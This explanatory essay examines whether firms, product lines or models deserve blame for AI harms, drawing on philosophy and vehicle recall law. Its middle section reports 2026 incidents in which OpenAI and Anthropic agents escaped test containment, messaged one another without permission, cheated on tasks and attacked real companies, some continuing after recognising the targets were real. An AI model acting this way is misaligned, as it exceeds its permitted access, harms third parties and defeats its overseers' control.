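# Who is to blame for what an AI model does: the firm, the product line or the model

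## What it means to blame a firm, a product line or a model

The question of moral responsibility for AI is who is at fault when an AI system does harm. In an invented case, a chatbot tells a man with kidney disease that he can safely double his dose of a painkiller, and he ends up in hospital. Ten months later its successor, which the company sells under the same name, gives another patient the same advice.

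Many parties could be blamed. The company trained both systems, some of its executives approved the releases, and some of its engineers chose the training examples. Perhaps a pharmacy chain put the chatbot on its website without testing it on questions about kidneys. The patients trusted it. The blame could also fall on the first chatbot, the second, or "the chatbot" as one continuing thing that has now done this twice. A headline would probably use the product's name for most of these at once.

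### Models, instances and lineages

A *model* is one trained set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the system responds to any input. Claude Opus 4.7, from the American company Anthropic, is a model. The number is its *version*, which marks its place in a series of releases. A model does nothing until it is run. A company runs many copies at once, and each copy, working on one conversation or task, is an *instance*. A *lineage* is the series of models a firm releases under one family name, as Anthropic does with Claude. A new model in a lineage may start from its predecessor's weights or from a fresh training run, and customers usually can't tell which.

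The *firm*, or developer, is the company that trains a model and decides to release it. A *deployer* uses a model in its own product. In the invented case, the deployer is the pharmacy chain. One company can be both, and there are often more than two layers. According to *LAAF* (2026), a proposal for organising accountability in applications built on language models, the company behind an application usually depends on someone else's closed model, third parties' interfaces, software that fetches documents for the model, and separate moderation filters. No single layer in that arrangement holds the responsibility.

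Even counting the AI systems involved can be hard. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) imagines a household in 2030 that lets a Claude agent speed up its internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a service built on another company's model, and sends out a cluster of small agents to probe nearby routers. Three months later the FBI comes to the house because the home network has been connecting through a defence contractor's. The small agents no longer exist. One could count the original Claude agent and its copies as one actor, since they started out identical, or as eighteen, since each had its own task and memory. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that a user talks to a virtual entity that belongs to one conversation's thread of memory, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware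 running it. If so, the two patients were dealing with different entities, and so were any two customers who used the first chatbot on the same afternoon.

### Causing a harm, answering for it, and paying for it

People say that a hurricane is to blame for a ruined harbour, or that the cat is to blame for the broken vase. Neal Tognazzini and Justin Coates give these examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) and point out that philosophers nearly always set this usage aside because it only names a cause. In this report, blaming someone means holding them at fault for a wrong. People give up this kind of blame when they forgive someone, and it doesn't apply to hurricanes.

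Someone can cause a harm without being morally responsible for it. A toddler who pulls on a tablecloth and breaks the dishes is not morally responsible for breaking them. The same can be true of adults. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, Matthew Talbert gives the case of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect.

A person can also be responsible for something without being to blame for it. A passer-by who smashes a car window to reach a baby in the heat is fully responsible for the broken window, but no sensible person blames them for it. Psychologists who study how people judge one another treat responsibility and blame as two separate steps. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, summarise the standard theory: judging someone responsible presupposes that they helped cause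 the event, and judging them blameworthy then involves weighing their justifications and excuses. Judging that someone deserves blame is also different from actually blaming them. Tognazzini and Coates mention an accomplice who sees that a partner's crime is wrong but admires the skill of it.

*Liability* is a legal duty to pay or repair, and it can exist without moral fault. If a delivery driver dents a parked car, the employer may have to pay for the damage even though it hired carefully and trained the driver well. Blame can also exist without liability. A friend who passes on a secret deserves blame but owes nothing that a court would enforce. The hospital patient might therefore win damages from a blameless company, or get nothing from one that is to blame. The second outcome is a realistic possibility for AI advice, since *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), drawing on legal reviews of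 therapy chatbots, finds no clear and uniform legal route for assigning responsibility when such advice harms a user. UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, however, requires that moral and legal responsibility always trace back to human beings at some stage of a system's life.

### Three senses of responsibility

"Responsible" is ambiguous even when the subject is plainly moral. The modern discussion goes back to a dispute between the philosophers Susan Wolf and Gary Watson. Wolf imagined JoJo, the son of a sadistic dictator, who grows up to be the same kind of tyrant and is wholeheartedly content with the desires he acts on. His cruelty is certainly his own, but Wolf thought it might be unfair to hold him responsible for it, because his upbringing left him unable to see that it was wrong.

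Watson replied in the 1996 article "Two Faces of Responsibility" by separating two questions. The first is *attributability*, or whether an act expresses the agent's character and values. JoJo's acts do, and saying so is already a serious moral assessment of JoJo. The second is *accountability*, under which people make demands on one another and respond adversely when someone fails to meet them. This raises a question of fairness that attributability does not. In Levy's summary of Watson in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, an agent is accountable for an act when others can fairly apply sanctions for it.

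In the 2015 book *Responsibility from the Margins*, David Shoemaker added a third sense, *answerability*, which concerns the agent's judgment. Others can ask an answerable agent for reasons, and a proper answer has to explain why the agent did this *instead of* something else, so the agent must be able to see the considerations on the other side as reasons. Shoemaker's evidence comes from people who seem open to some kinds of blame but not others. On this account, psychopaths are fair targets of disdain for their cruelty, so the cruelty is attributable to them. But their difficulty in seeing other people's interests as reasons puts them largely beyond answerability, and their lack of empathy puts them beyond accountability. With some adults with mild intellectual disabilities, it may be inappropriate to criticise their poor moral judgment but appropriate to demand that they feel what they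 have done to somebody.

Some philosophers dispute that accountability requires this much. Shoemaker ties it to a form of anger that aims to make the wrongdoer understand, so he thinks it is pointless to direct that anger at anyone who cannot. Talbert (2016), reviewing Shoemaker's book *Responsibility from the Margins*, objects that people also feel angry blame toward the dead and toward committed torturers whom nobody expects to listen. He suspects that there is a kind of blame that merely registers another intelligent being's unjustified cruelty, whether or not that being could ever take part in a moral conversation. Philosophers often called attributionists, including T. M. Scanlon and Angela Smith, go further and hold that attributability is enough for full blame. If they are right, the bar for blaming an unusual agent is much lower than Shoemaker sets it.

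The chatbot fits these senses of blame to different degrees. Two successive models gave the same bad advice, which suggests a stable disposition, but it is disputed whether that disposition belongs to the models or to a company with careless habits. A patient could ask the chatbot why it gave the advice and get a fluent answer, but that answer may not describe what produced the advice. As for sanctions, the company can pay a fine. It could also retrain or withdraw the model, but it takes some argument to show that either would be a punishment and not a repair.

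### The usual conditions for blame

Most philosophers think blameworthiness requires at least control and knowledge. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility*, Chandra Sripada gives force and coercion as examples of conditions under which a person lacks control. One influential account bases control on reasons-responsiveness, the capacity to notice reasons for and against an act and to change course because of them.

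In *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018), Fernando Rudy-Hiller uses an accident in a gym to illustrate the knowledge needed for blame. John presses a button on the wall and starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on. She falls and breaks an arm. To be blameworthy, John would seem to need some awareness of what he is doing, what makes it wrong, what it may lead to and what he could do instead. If he thought the button was a light switch, he has an excuse.

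On most accounts, ignorance doesn't excuse John if it is his own fault, for example if he didn't bother to read a sign over the button. Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen hold that the person must have knowingly done wrong at some point leading up to the act, so John is to blame only if he skipped the sign while aware that he shouldn't. Others think it is enough that he could and should have known. This disagreement matters for the company in the invented case, because quite likely nobody there ever thought "this model will give dangerous advice about kidneys, and we will sell it anyway". On Zimmerman and Rosen's view, the company's people may then escape blame for both injuries. On the other view, they may escape blame for the first, but the second is much harder to excuse, assuming they had heard about the first.

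The third condition is moral competence, the ability to recognise moral considerations and respond to them. JoJo lacks this ability. Ignorance of a fact gave John an excuse in the light switch case, but others can still demand care of him. A toddler lacks moral competence and is exempt, because it makes no sense to demand better of a toddler. Someone who denies that a model can be blameworthy will usually be claiming that it is exempt in this way, so showing that the model had the relevant medical facts in its weights does not rebut the claim.

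Yu and colleagues give an example in which several of these conditions distinguish between people involved in the same harm. During an artillery exercise, a general orders a strike and lets a platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings. The general doesn't know that workers are cleaning inside one of them. The platoon leader knows and picks that building, and the soldier who carries out the order also knows. All three helped cause the injuries, but the general lacked knowledge and the soldier acted under orders, while the platoon leader had neither excuse. When no person controlled or could foresee what a machine did, and the machine is exempt, nobody is left to blame. Philosophers call this a *responsibility gap*.

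### The product-line view and its rivals

On the **product-line view**, a lineage is a line of goods, like a car sold over many model years. It has no agency of its own, and fault for what its models do lies with the maker.

One rival view starts from the many people involved in a harm. Annotators, engineers, managers, deployers and users each contribute a little, often so little that none of them seems to be at fault. This difficulty is known as the *problem of many hands*.

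On a second rival view, the **model** itself can deserve praise and blame, at least when its decisions are its own in a strong enough sense.

The last extends this to **the lineage**, on the view that enough carries over from one model to the next for people to hold the current one to account, or credit it, for what earlier ones did.

### Where the four views part

The firm, the product line and the model differ most obviously in agency. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), a paper on how language models use language, sorts the literature into two camps. Accommodating philosophers think that an AI system could in principle be a moral agent if its organisation were complex enough to give it rationality, interactivity and normative judgment. Sceptics reply that present systems lack consciousness or moral understanding, or that they act in accordance with reasons but not *for* them. *Why Sampling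 Is Not Choosing* (2026) takes the sceptical side for every system built on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It argues that a mechanism that turns inputs into probable next words has no intentions or commitments of its own, so there is no one in the model to hold responsible, even though people can judge its outputs right or wrong. Philosophers also disagree about whether a firm has agency. Some regard it as a *group agent*, an organisation that forms decisions of its own, and others see only the people in it.

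The lineage view requires that something that could be at fault persist between versions, whether a character, a set of commitments or a memory. It is not enough that the second chatbot repeated the first one's error, just as we don't blame a car when a brake defect persists from one model year to the next. Arbel and colleagues run into a practical form of the same problem. A sanction can deter an AI agent only if it falls on the agent that did the wrong and on nothing else, so there must be a way to tell which later system, if any, is that agent.

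They can put it in those terms because of their view of what sanctions are for, which is a third point of disagreement. In their argument, a penalty works if it sets back the AI's goals enough that a competent agent will refrain next time, whether or not the AI is conscious. Moritz Schlick defended a similar idea in 1930, when he wrote that to ask who is responsible is only to ask where a reward or punishment would be effective. R. Jay Wallace has objected that this leaves out the attitude involved in blame, which is directed at a particular wrongdoer for a past act. Theories of this type also have trouble explaining why it is wrong to punish an innocent person when doing so would have good effects. On another account, blame is a form of protest, and the injured patient can protest even if nobody's future conduct will change. A reader who sides with Schlick could easily accept sanctions on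 a model and still think, with Wallace, that blaming it in the full sense is a mistake.

Finally, the views differ over whether blaming one party lessens another's blame. In law it need not. Arbel and colleagues imagine that a Wal-Mart employee goes on a murderous rampage and courts can hold only Wal-Mart liable. Actual law can hold the employee liable, and Wal-Mart too if its managers directed the crime or could easily have prevented it. Arbel and colleagues want the law to be able to hold both AI agents and the people behind them liable in the same way. Moral blame may well work similarly, since a getaway driver is no less guilty because the robber is guilty too. But people's attention is limited, so attention to one party may leave less for another. As *LAAF* describes it, an affected user deals first with the system, which seems to do the responding, and would turn to the humans who might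 have to answer for it only in a second phase, which the user may never reach.

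## Who was blamed when AI models broke into real companies in 2026

In July 2026 the public learned that AI models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic had broken into the systems of real companies while the developers were testing the models. Both developers, one of the victims and the attorneys general of several US states have since given different answers about where the fault lies. No human had ordered the models to attack these companies, but the developers had designed the tests and had chosen to run them without some of their usual safeguards.

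### The break-ins

Both developers were measuring how well their models could hack. In such an *evaluation*, a model tries to break into a practice target, and the result helps the developer decide what protections the model needs before release. Developers usually leave those protections off during the test to see the most the model can do, which is safe only if the test environment has no internet access.

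On July 16 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an intruder had broken into part of its production systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a system of AI agents had run the whole attack. The company didn't know which model the agents used or who had started them, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

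Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI was testing them on a set of very hard hacking problems. The agents bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet, and they targeted Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold the answers to the problems.

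OpenAI published a fuller account on August 26, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It traces the trouble back to May, when agents in training began to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet, although OpenAI had given them neither ability. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. In early July the agents' activity took down an internal service, and the people leading the response didn't know about the messages or what they meant. OpenAI then restarted the hacking tests, and within days the agents were collaborating again.

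Some agents read the messages, judged the attack unethical and stayed out of it. One agent reasoned that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the hesitant agent took this as permission and carried on.

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reported on July 30 that it had checked 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open.

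In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to have the same name as the fictional target, and each time it kept going after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public site for programmers. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model then got into a security company's database. An internal research model broke into another company's application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed anything.

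In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which the first search had missed. It happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

### Whom the companies blamed

Before it knew whose agents had broken in, Hugging Face wrote only of an "attacker". The only firms it criticised were the providers of commercial AI models, whose safety filters had blocked its requests for help analysing the attack. Once OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said that "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. His statement clears OpenAI of malice but not of carelessness, which is what nearly all of its later accusers blame it for.

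OpenAI neither apologized nor admitted fault in its July statement. It described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to the test, explained that it had deliberately switched off safeguards to measure hacking ability, and concluded that safety must keep pace with capability. A week later it added that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted researchers' access to it. Laboratories handle hazards this way, and nothing in the statement suggests that OpenAI meant these steps as a punishment.

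By August OpenAI was spreading the blame more widely. It found four kinds of misbehaviour in the models: cheating on tasks, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from one another. It also said it should have responded sooner to warning signs in May and June. Its monitoring system, which checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, was not running on these tests. If the current version had been running, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI also found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and software.

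Those figures come from OpenAI's own tests after the event, but a company has little reason to exaggerate how easily it could have prevented an accident. They matter because blame usually requires control, and OpenAI already had precautions that would probably have worked but hadn't applied them here. The August account contains both the claim that AI agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed" and the admission that "this incident should never have occurred".

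Two outside organisations, METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, published their own report on the same day. OpenAI described their task as assessing how the models had behaved. That is a narrower question than whether the company had been careless, so even a thorough report would leave much of the dispute over OpenAI's conduct unaddressed.

Anthropic at first blamed mainly the test set-up, judging in July that the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around a model, and an alignment failure is one in which the model itself behaves in ways its developer didn't intend. Anthropic argued that the models had acted on a mistaken belief, because the company had told them that nothing they could reach was real. That argument was always weaker for Opus 4.7, which had recognised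 that its target was real, though in two of the four runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Even in July, Anthropic wrote that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever it believed.

Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It linked this to a "blameless postmortem culture", the engineers' practice of investigating a failure without looking for a culprit. Anthropic was promising to do the whole job of repair, but it did not admit that it alone was to blame. In the same sentence it wrote that many factors had contributed, and elsewhere that precautions on Irregular's side as well as its own could have prevented the incidents. It also listed ways in which its case differed from OpenAI's, including that it had found the problem through its own review.

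In September, Anthropic withdrew part of its July judgment and found two faults in the models. These were *biased reasoning*, a tendency to dismiss or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and *recklessness*, a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. Anthropic conceded that it shouldn't have relied on Claude's own statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. It was most worried by Mythos 5, which kept describing its surroundings as a simulation despite clear evidence that they were real. When researchers replayed the episode with stronger evidence, Mythos 5 mostly went on attacking. The company found no sign that any model had pursued a goal beyond its assigned task or tried to hide what it had done.

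If Anthropic's revised judgment is right, the excuse of ignorance mostly fails, at least for Mythos 5, which avoided information that would have told it what it was doing. In a person this would be a fault of character, so readers who think models can deserve blame will take the September findings very seriously. The findings don't weaken the case against Anthropic, however. On the product-line view, July's account described a sound product that escaped through a gap in its test environment, while September's added a defect in the product itself, and Anthropic is responsible for both the gap and the defect.

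Anthropic accepted much of this. It wrote that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe, that it could find no single cause in its training, and that the incidents wouldn't have happened if it had isolated the tests as intended. It also signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents over an initial eight weeks. METR can read the records of the models' actions and question Anthropic's employees, who may share confidential information, so it can ask what people at the company knew and when.

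### The states' case against OpenAI

State officials blamed OpenAI from the start. On August 3 Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, announced that she was leading 15 states in demanding transparency and accountability from the company. *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026) said that OpenAI had "unleashed an experimental artificial intelligence model" without reasonable controls. Three weeks later Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, subpoenaed the company, and his office used almost the same words (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). "Unleashed" likens the model to something like a dangerous dog, and when such a dog bites, people blame the owner who let it off the lead.

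In September OpenAI apologised to a different government, Australia's. OpenAI's models had accessed four Australian agencies in June, before the attack on Hugging Face (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*).

California went furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September, served a subpoena at the end of the month and sued in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is against two corporate bodies, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, and up to a hundred others whom the state hasn't identified. It names no executive or engineer, and it refers to "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face", as though the company had carried out the attack itself.

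California mainly alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, making the attack "entirely foreseeable". It also alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by assuring them that it ran such tests under strict control, and that it obstructed the investigation. The state blames this on "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth and rapid model development" over safety. It is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law, which protects rights that a community shares. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants court orders to stop the practices and remove the danger, the return of any profits from the practices, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each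 defendant.

Apart from the charge of misleading the public, the state's main moral accusation is that OpenAI was culpably ignorant or worse. How well that holds up depends on what OpenAI knew. In its August account, the company disclosed that one of its teams had seen agents on the internet in late May, which helps the state. But the account also shows that the people who handled the July outage didn't understand what that team had seen, and one team's knowledge is not quite the same as the company's. The two sides also disagree about who discovered the attack. The state says OpenAI admits that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. OpenAI says its own monitoring raised an alarm on July 19 and it then notified Hugging Face. Either way, Hugging Face had published its disclosure three days before that alarm.

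The state also points to other incidents, saying OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these. The number alone doesn't show how bad the incidents were, and OpenAI had written in July that it had found nothing else on the scale of Hugging Face. Some were serious, though. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, reports the state's allegations that agents gained administrator access to key OpenAI systems and that some reached other organisations' employee records, including names, birth dates and addresses.

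OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab", according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). The complaint of unfairness has some merit. Anthropic's models had also broken into real systems, and METR has told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems or written instructions to control models under test, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). But the reply is a weak defence against blame and may even hurt OpenAI, because OpenAI could foresee a danger that every major lab had identified.

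The state pleads its facts "on information and belief", which means it believes them but has yet to prove them. Bonta defended the decision to sue in a newsletter on November 22 (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026), and the court had not ruled on any of the claims by then.

### The dispute over the word "rogue"

The day after OpenAI's announcement, the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle ran Fatimah (2026), *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. Many others also used the word "rogue". OpenAI used it in neither its July statement nor its August account, although its description of hyperfocused models that went "to extreme lengths" certainly invited the word. Within a week, Wilkins (2026), *Suspicion Grows About OpenAI's Tale About Its Rogue Hacker AI*, reported doubts about the story.

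Critics object to calling a model "rogue" because a rogue is someone who breaks away from an authority that had things in order. The word suggests that the company had taken reasonable care and that nobody could have expected what followed. Using it gives the firm the two classic excuses, lack of control and lack of knowledge, before anyone has looked at the facts. California makes this objection in its complaint, which dismisses "science fiction fantasies of 'rogue' AI systems run amok". Bonta was blunter at a press conference, saying "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines," as Wells (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*.

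A defender of the word can answer that the models took harmful steps nobody had ordered. The open internet connection explains how Mythos 5 could reach real computers, but not why it interpreted the evidence as it did. Anthropic produced its September findings because its purely operational account had left that out. The agents in OpenAI's tests met the same messages in the same badly guarded environment, and some joined the attack while others declined. Writing only of "OpenAI's attack" omits this difference. A company that repairs its test environments but doesn't change its models' dispositions will also release them to its customers.

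California also thinks the models' conduct matters. It alleges that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably", that they often take destructive and deceptive actions to finish a task, and that OpenAI is well aware of this. The state uses the models' bad choices as evidence against the firm, because a company that knows its models behave this way has more reason to contain them. So the two sides can agree that the models chose badly. The word "rogue" is misleading when it implies that the choice surprised a careful company, which OpenAI's own August account makes hard to believe.

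## The case for blaming only the firm, and what product recalls show

California is suing OpenAI's two corporate bodies and not its models, much as someone who falls off a bad ladder sues the company that made it. The argument behind the product-line view explains why that seems right:

1. A lineage is a product line, and a product line is a kind of artefact, something that people design and make.
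2. Artefacts have defects, not faults.
3. Only an agent can be at fault.
4. The agent that chose the design, the tests and the release is the firm.
5. So when a model in the lineage does harm, the blame lands on the firm.

People who argue this way often add that only the firm is to blame. A defect is a flaw that makes a thing unsafe, and a fault is a failure to do what one should have done. A ladder with a cracked rung has a defect, while the manager who cancelled the inspections is at fault.

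The philosopher Deborah Johnson defends the premises about artefacts and agents in *Computer systems* (2006). She starts from the standard philosophical account of action, in which an agent's beliefs, desires and what she calls an "intending to act" cause an outward movement that affects someone who can be helped or harmed. Johnson grants that a computer can meet every condition except having these mental states. For example, its internal workings can switch off a life-support machine and harm a patient. But she thinks an intending to act comes from freedom. John and Jack may have the same beliefs about Mary, the same wish to stop her and a gun within reach, yet only John forms the intention and shoots. She thinks nothing in a computer corresponds to John's forming of that intention.

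Johnson doesn't regard computers as morally neutral. She imagines a landmine that kills a child years after a war. Nobody intended that child's death, but a designer built the mine to explode under pressure and soldiers chose the field. She then imagines a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them and improves with practice, until neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it does so. She thinks the added complexity makes no difference: "Even when it learns, it learns as it was programmed to learn." In her view, the designer and the user are taking a risk with something they can't predict. She concludes that computers can be "moral entities but not alone moral agents". She also worries that calling them independent agents is "dangerous because it disconnects computer behavior from human behavior" and so discourages people from stepping in to improve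 the design.

Public figures now talk in the same way about much more capable systems. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, did so when he refused to let OpenAI blame its machines. Mauricio Peña, chief safety officer of Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, did so in December 2025, after Waymo's robotaxis had driven past stopped school buses. He said that high standards meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better", according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). By "our behavior" he meant what the cars had done. Both men assumed that a company is responsible for what its machines do, though neither was offering a theory of agency and Bonta was trying to win a lawsuit.

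### How a vehicle recall works

The product-line view compares AI models to cars, and American law has a detailed procedure for dealing with a defect in a line of cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) runs it.

Either the maker or the government can decide that there is a defect. Under section 30118 of the U.S. Code, *Notification of defects and noncompliance*, a maker that learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it affects safety must notify the government and the vehicles' owners, buyers and dealers. The government can also test or investigate vehicles. If it initially decides there is a safety defect, it sends the maker its evidence and publishes a notice. The maker can then argue that there is no defect or that the defect doesn't affect safety, and other interested people can present arguments too. If the government still finds a safety defect, it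 orders the maker to notify owners and fix it. The maker is exempt from these duties if it persuades the government that the defect is inconsequential to safety.

Next, the maker defines the affected units in a report to NHTSA. It gives their number and production dates, describes the defect, and explains how the recalled units differ from similar ones it isn't recalling. It also lists what it knew and did, in order, which makes these reports useful evidence for working out who was at fault.

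Section 30120 of the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* requires the maker to remedy the defect free of charge by repairing the vehicle, replacing it, or refunding the price less depreciation, whichever the maker prefers. If it chooses repair but doesn't fix the vehicle adequately within a reasonable time, it must replace the vehicle or give the refund. The remedy doesn't have to be free if the first buyer bought the vehicle more than fifteen years before the recall. Neither section makes these duties depend on whether the maker was careless.

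### Which units a recall covers

In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars because of Autosteer, a feature that helps to steer, brake and accelerate while the driver supervises. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), the feature's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". Tesla identified the defective component as every version of Autosteer before the one with the fix. The recall therefore covered four car models across twelve model years (the Model S from 2012 to 2023, the Model X from 2016, the Model 3 from 2017 and the Model Y from 2020), but only cars that had Autosteer.

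Takata, a Japanese supplier, sold many carmakers air-bag inflators whose propellant could degrade over the years until the inflator ruptured. In May 2015 the company acknowledged the defect at the government's insistence, which brought the total to nearly 34 million vehicles, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *U.S Department of Transportation Announces Steps to Address Takata Air Bag Defects* (2015). A year later NHTSA confirmed the root cause, and the U.S. Department of Transportation (2016) announced the recall of another 35 to 40 million inflators. By January 2021 the recalls covered about 67 million inflators in vehicles from nineteen manufacturers, according to NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2021). Choosing a different brand gave buyers little protection, because rival carmakers were recalling vehicles for the same reason.

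Makers of self-driving software can draw the boundary of a recall by release date. In May 2025 Waymo recalled 1,212 units running software older than the release of November 7, 2024 (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, 2025). After the school bus incidents, it recalled 3,067 units running releases from August 20, 2025, up to but not including that of November 5 (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). With this software, a car would stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing, then sometimes drive on too early. A feature that kept the cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles had caused no such trouble before, but the August release changed how the software predicted other road users' movements, and it began to treat the car as blocking the bus. The same car was therefore outside the recall's terms in July, inside them in October, and running replacement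 software by December.

That recall covered eleven weeks of releases within one generation of the software. In May 2026 Waymo issued a much wider recall, covering 3,791 units across its fifth and sixth generations, because on faster roads the cars might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) dates the incident that prompted the recall to April 20.

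In all these cases, the recall covers the products that have the defect, regardless of their name. Applying this to AI models would mean asking which models share the flaw, and the family name would be only a rough guide. A flaw from one round of training might affect a single version, while a flaw in a widely used set of training examples might affect several firms' models, as the Takata inflators affected nineteen carmakers. A flaw in one model would turn up in every product that deployers had built on it, whatever they called it.

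The comparison with product recalls is weaker here because a model's flaw can be harder to trace. NHTSA could extend the Takata recalls with some confidence because it knew why the inflators ruptured. When Anthropic investigated its models' break-ins, it could find no single cause in its training. A developer in that position can't list the models that contain a faulty part, so it would have to test each model for the behaviour. A test can miss behaviour that is rare or appears only in certain situations.

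### Repair without a finding of fault

Tesla recalled two million cars, stating that it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but was acting to resolve the agency's investigation. Nobody had to prove carelessness and Tesla admitted none, but it still had to provide the remedy.

Waymo's flooded road recall is an even clearer example. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove in. That same day, the company restricted where and when its cars could operate, and four days later its safety board decided on a recall. Perhaps Waymo should have foreseen floods, but it would have had the same duty to fix the software even if it had taken every reasonable precaution.

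In the Takata case, the government did more than require repairs. According to NHTSA's *Takata Recall Spotlight*, it also imposed record civil penalties and put the company under a consent order, a binding agreement that ends a dispute with a regulator. Officials could do this because the law treats penalties and repairs separately. Some courts even make a company that buys a product line pay for injuries from units the previous owner sold, which does not imply that the buyer did anything wrong.

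So critics of an AI firm can't treat a fix as an admission of blame, and the firm can't treat it as settling the question. When OpenAI locked away its research model, or Anthropic promised to approach repairs as if it alone were responsible, each did roughly what a recall would have required of a blameless maker. Recalls also give the argument above only limited support, because they show that the law can make one company liable for fixing a defect across a whole product line, while the argument's conclusion is about blame.

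### When the maker already knew

Teslas built in 2016 and 2023 could have the same defect, but Tesla knew more when it built the later ones. In August 2021 NHTSA opened an investigation into eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas with Autosteer switched on. When Tesla sold new cars in 2022, it therefore knew that the regulator had doubts about the feature. Lawyers call such information *notice*, meaning that it would lead a careful person to investigate a danger or act on it.

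Notice matters morally because it weakens the excuse of ignorance. Once a maker has reports of accidents, each later release is a new decision made with that knowledge, and can be worse even if the defect is identical. Time alone doesn't add blame, so if a flaw stayed undetectable for a decade, the maker would be no more to blame for the tenth model year than for the first. Suspicion also counts for less than knowledge, and if Tesla had honest and well-founded reasons to disagree with NHTSA, the two years of investigation count less against it.

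Waymo's school bus problem shows how quickly a maker's position can change. The first known incident happened on September 22, 2025. Engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo installed new software between November 5 and 17. Up to then the main complaint against the company would be that it hadn't caught the problem in testing. On November 24 NHTSA's Tanya Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, noted 19 violations documented by the Austin school district and asked whether Waymo had stopped driving there while children were travelling to and from school, as the district wanted. The incidents continued, and the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, has been examining two from January 2026. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether the fix had been adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles, and found that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said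 it had finished installing the new software, according to Coglianese (2026), in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA hasn't yet determined the cause, and the later incidents may have a different one. Even so, from January at the latest Waymo couldn't assume that its fix had worked.

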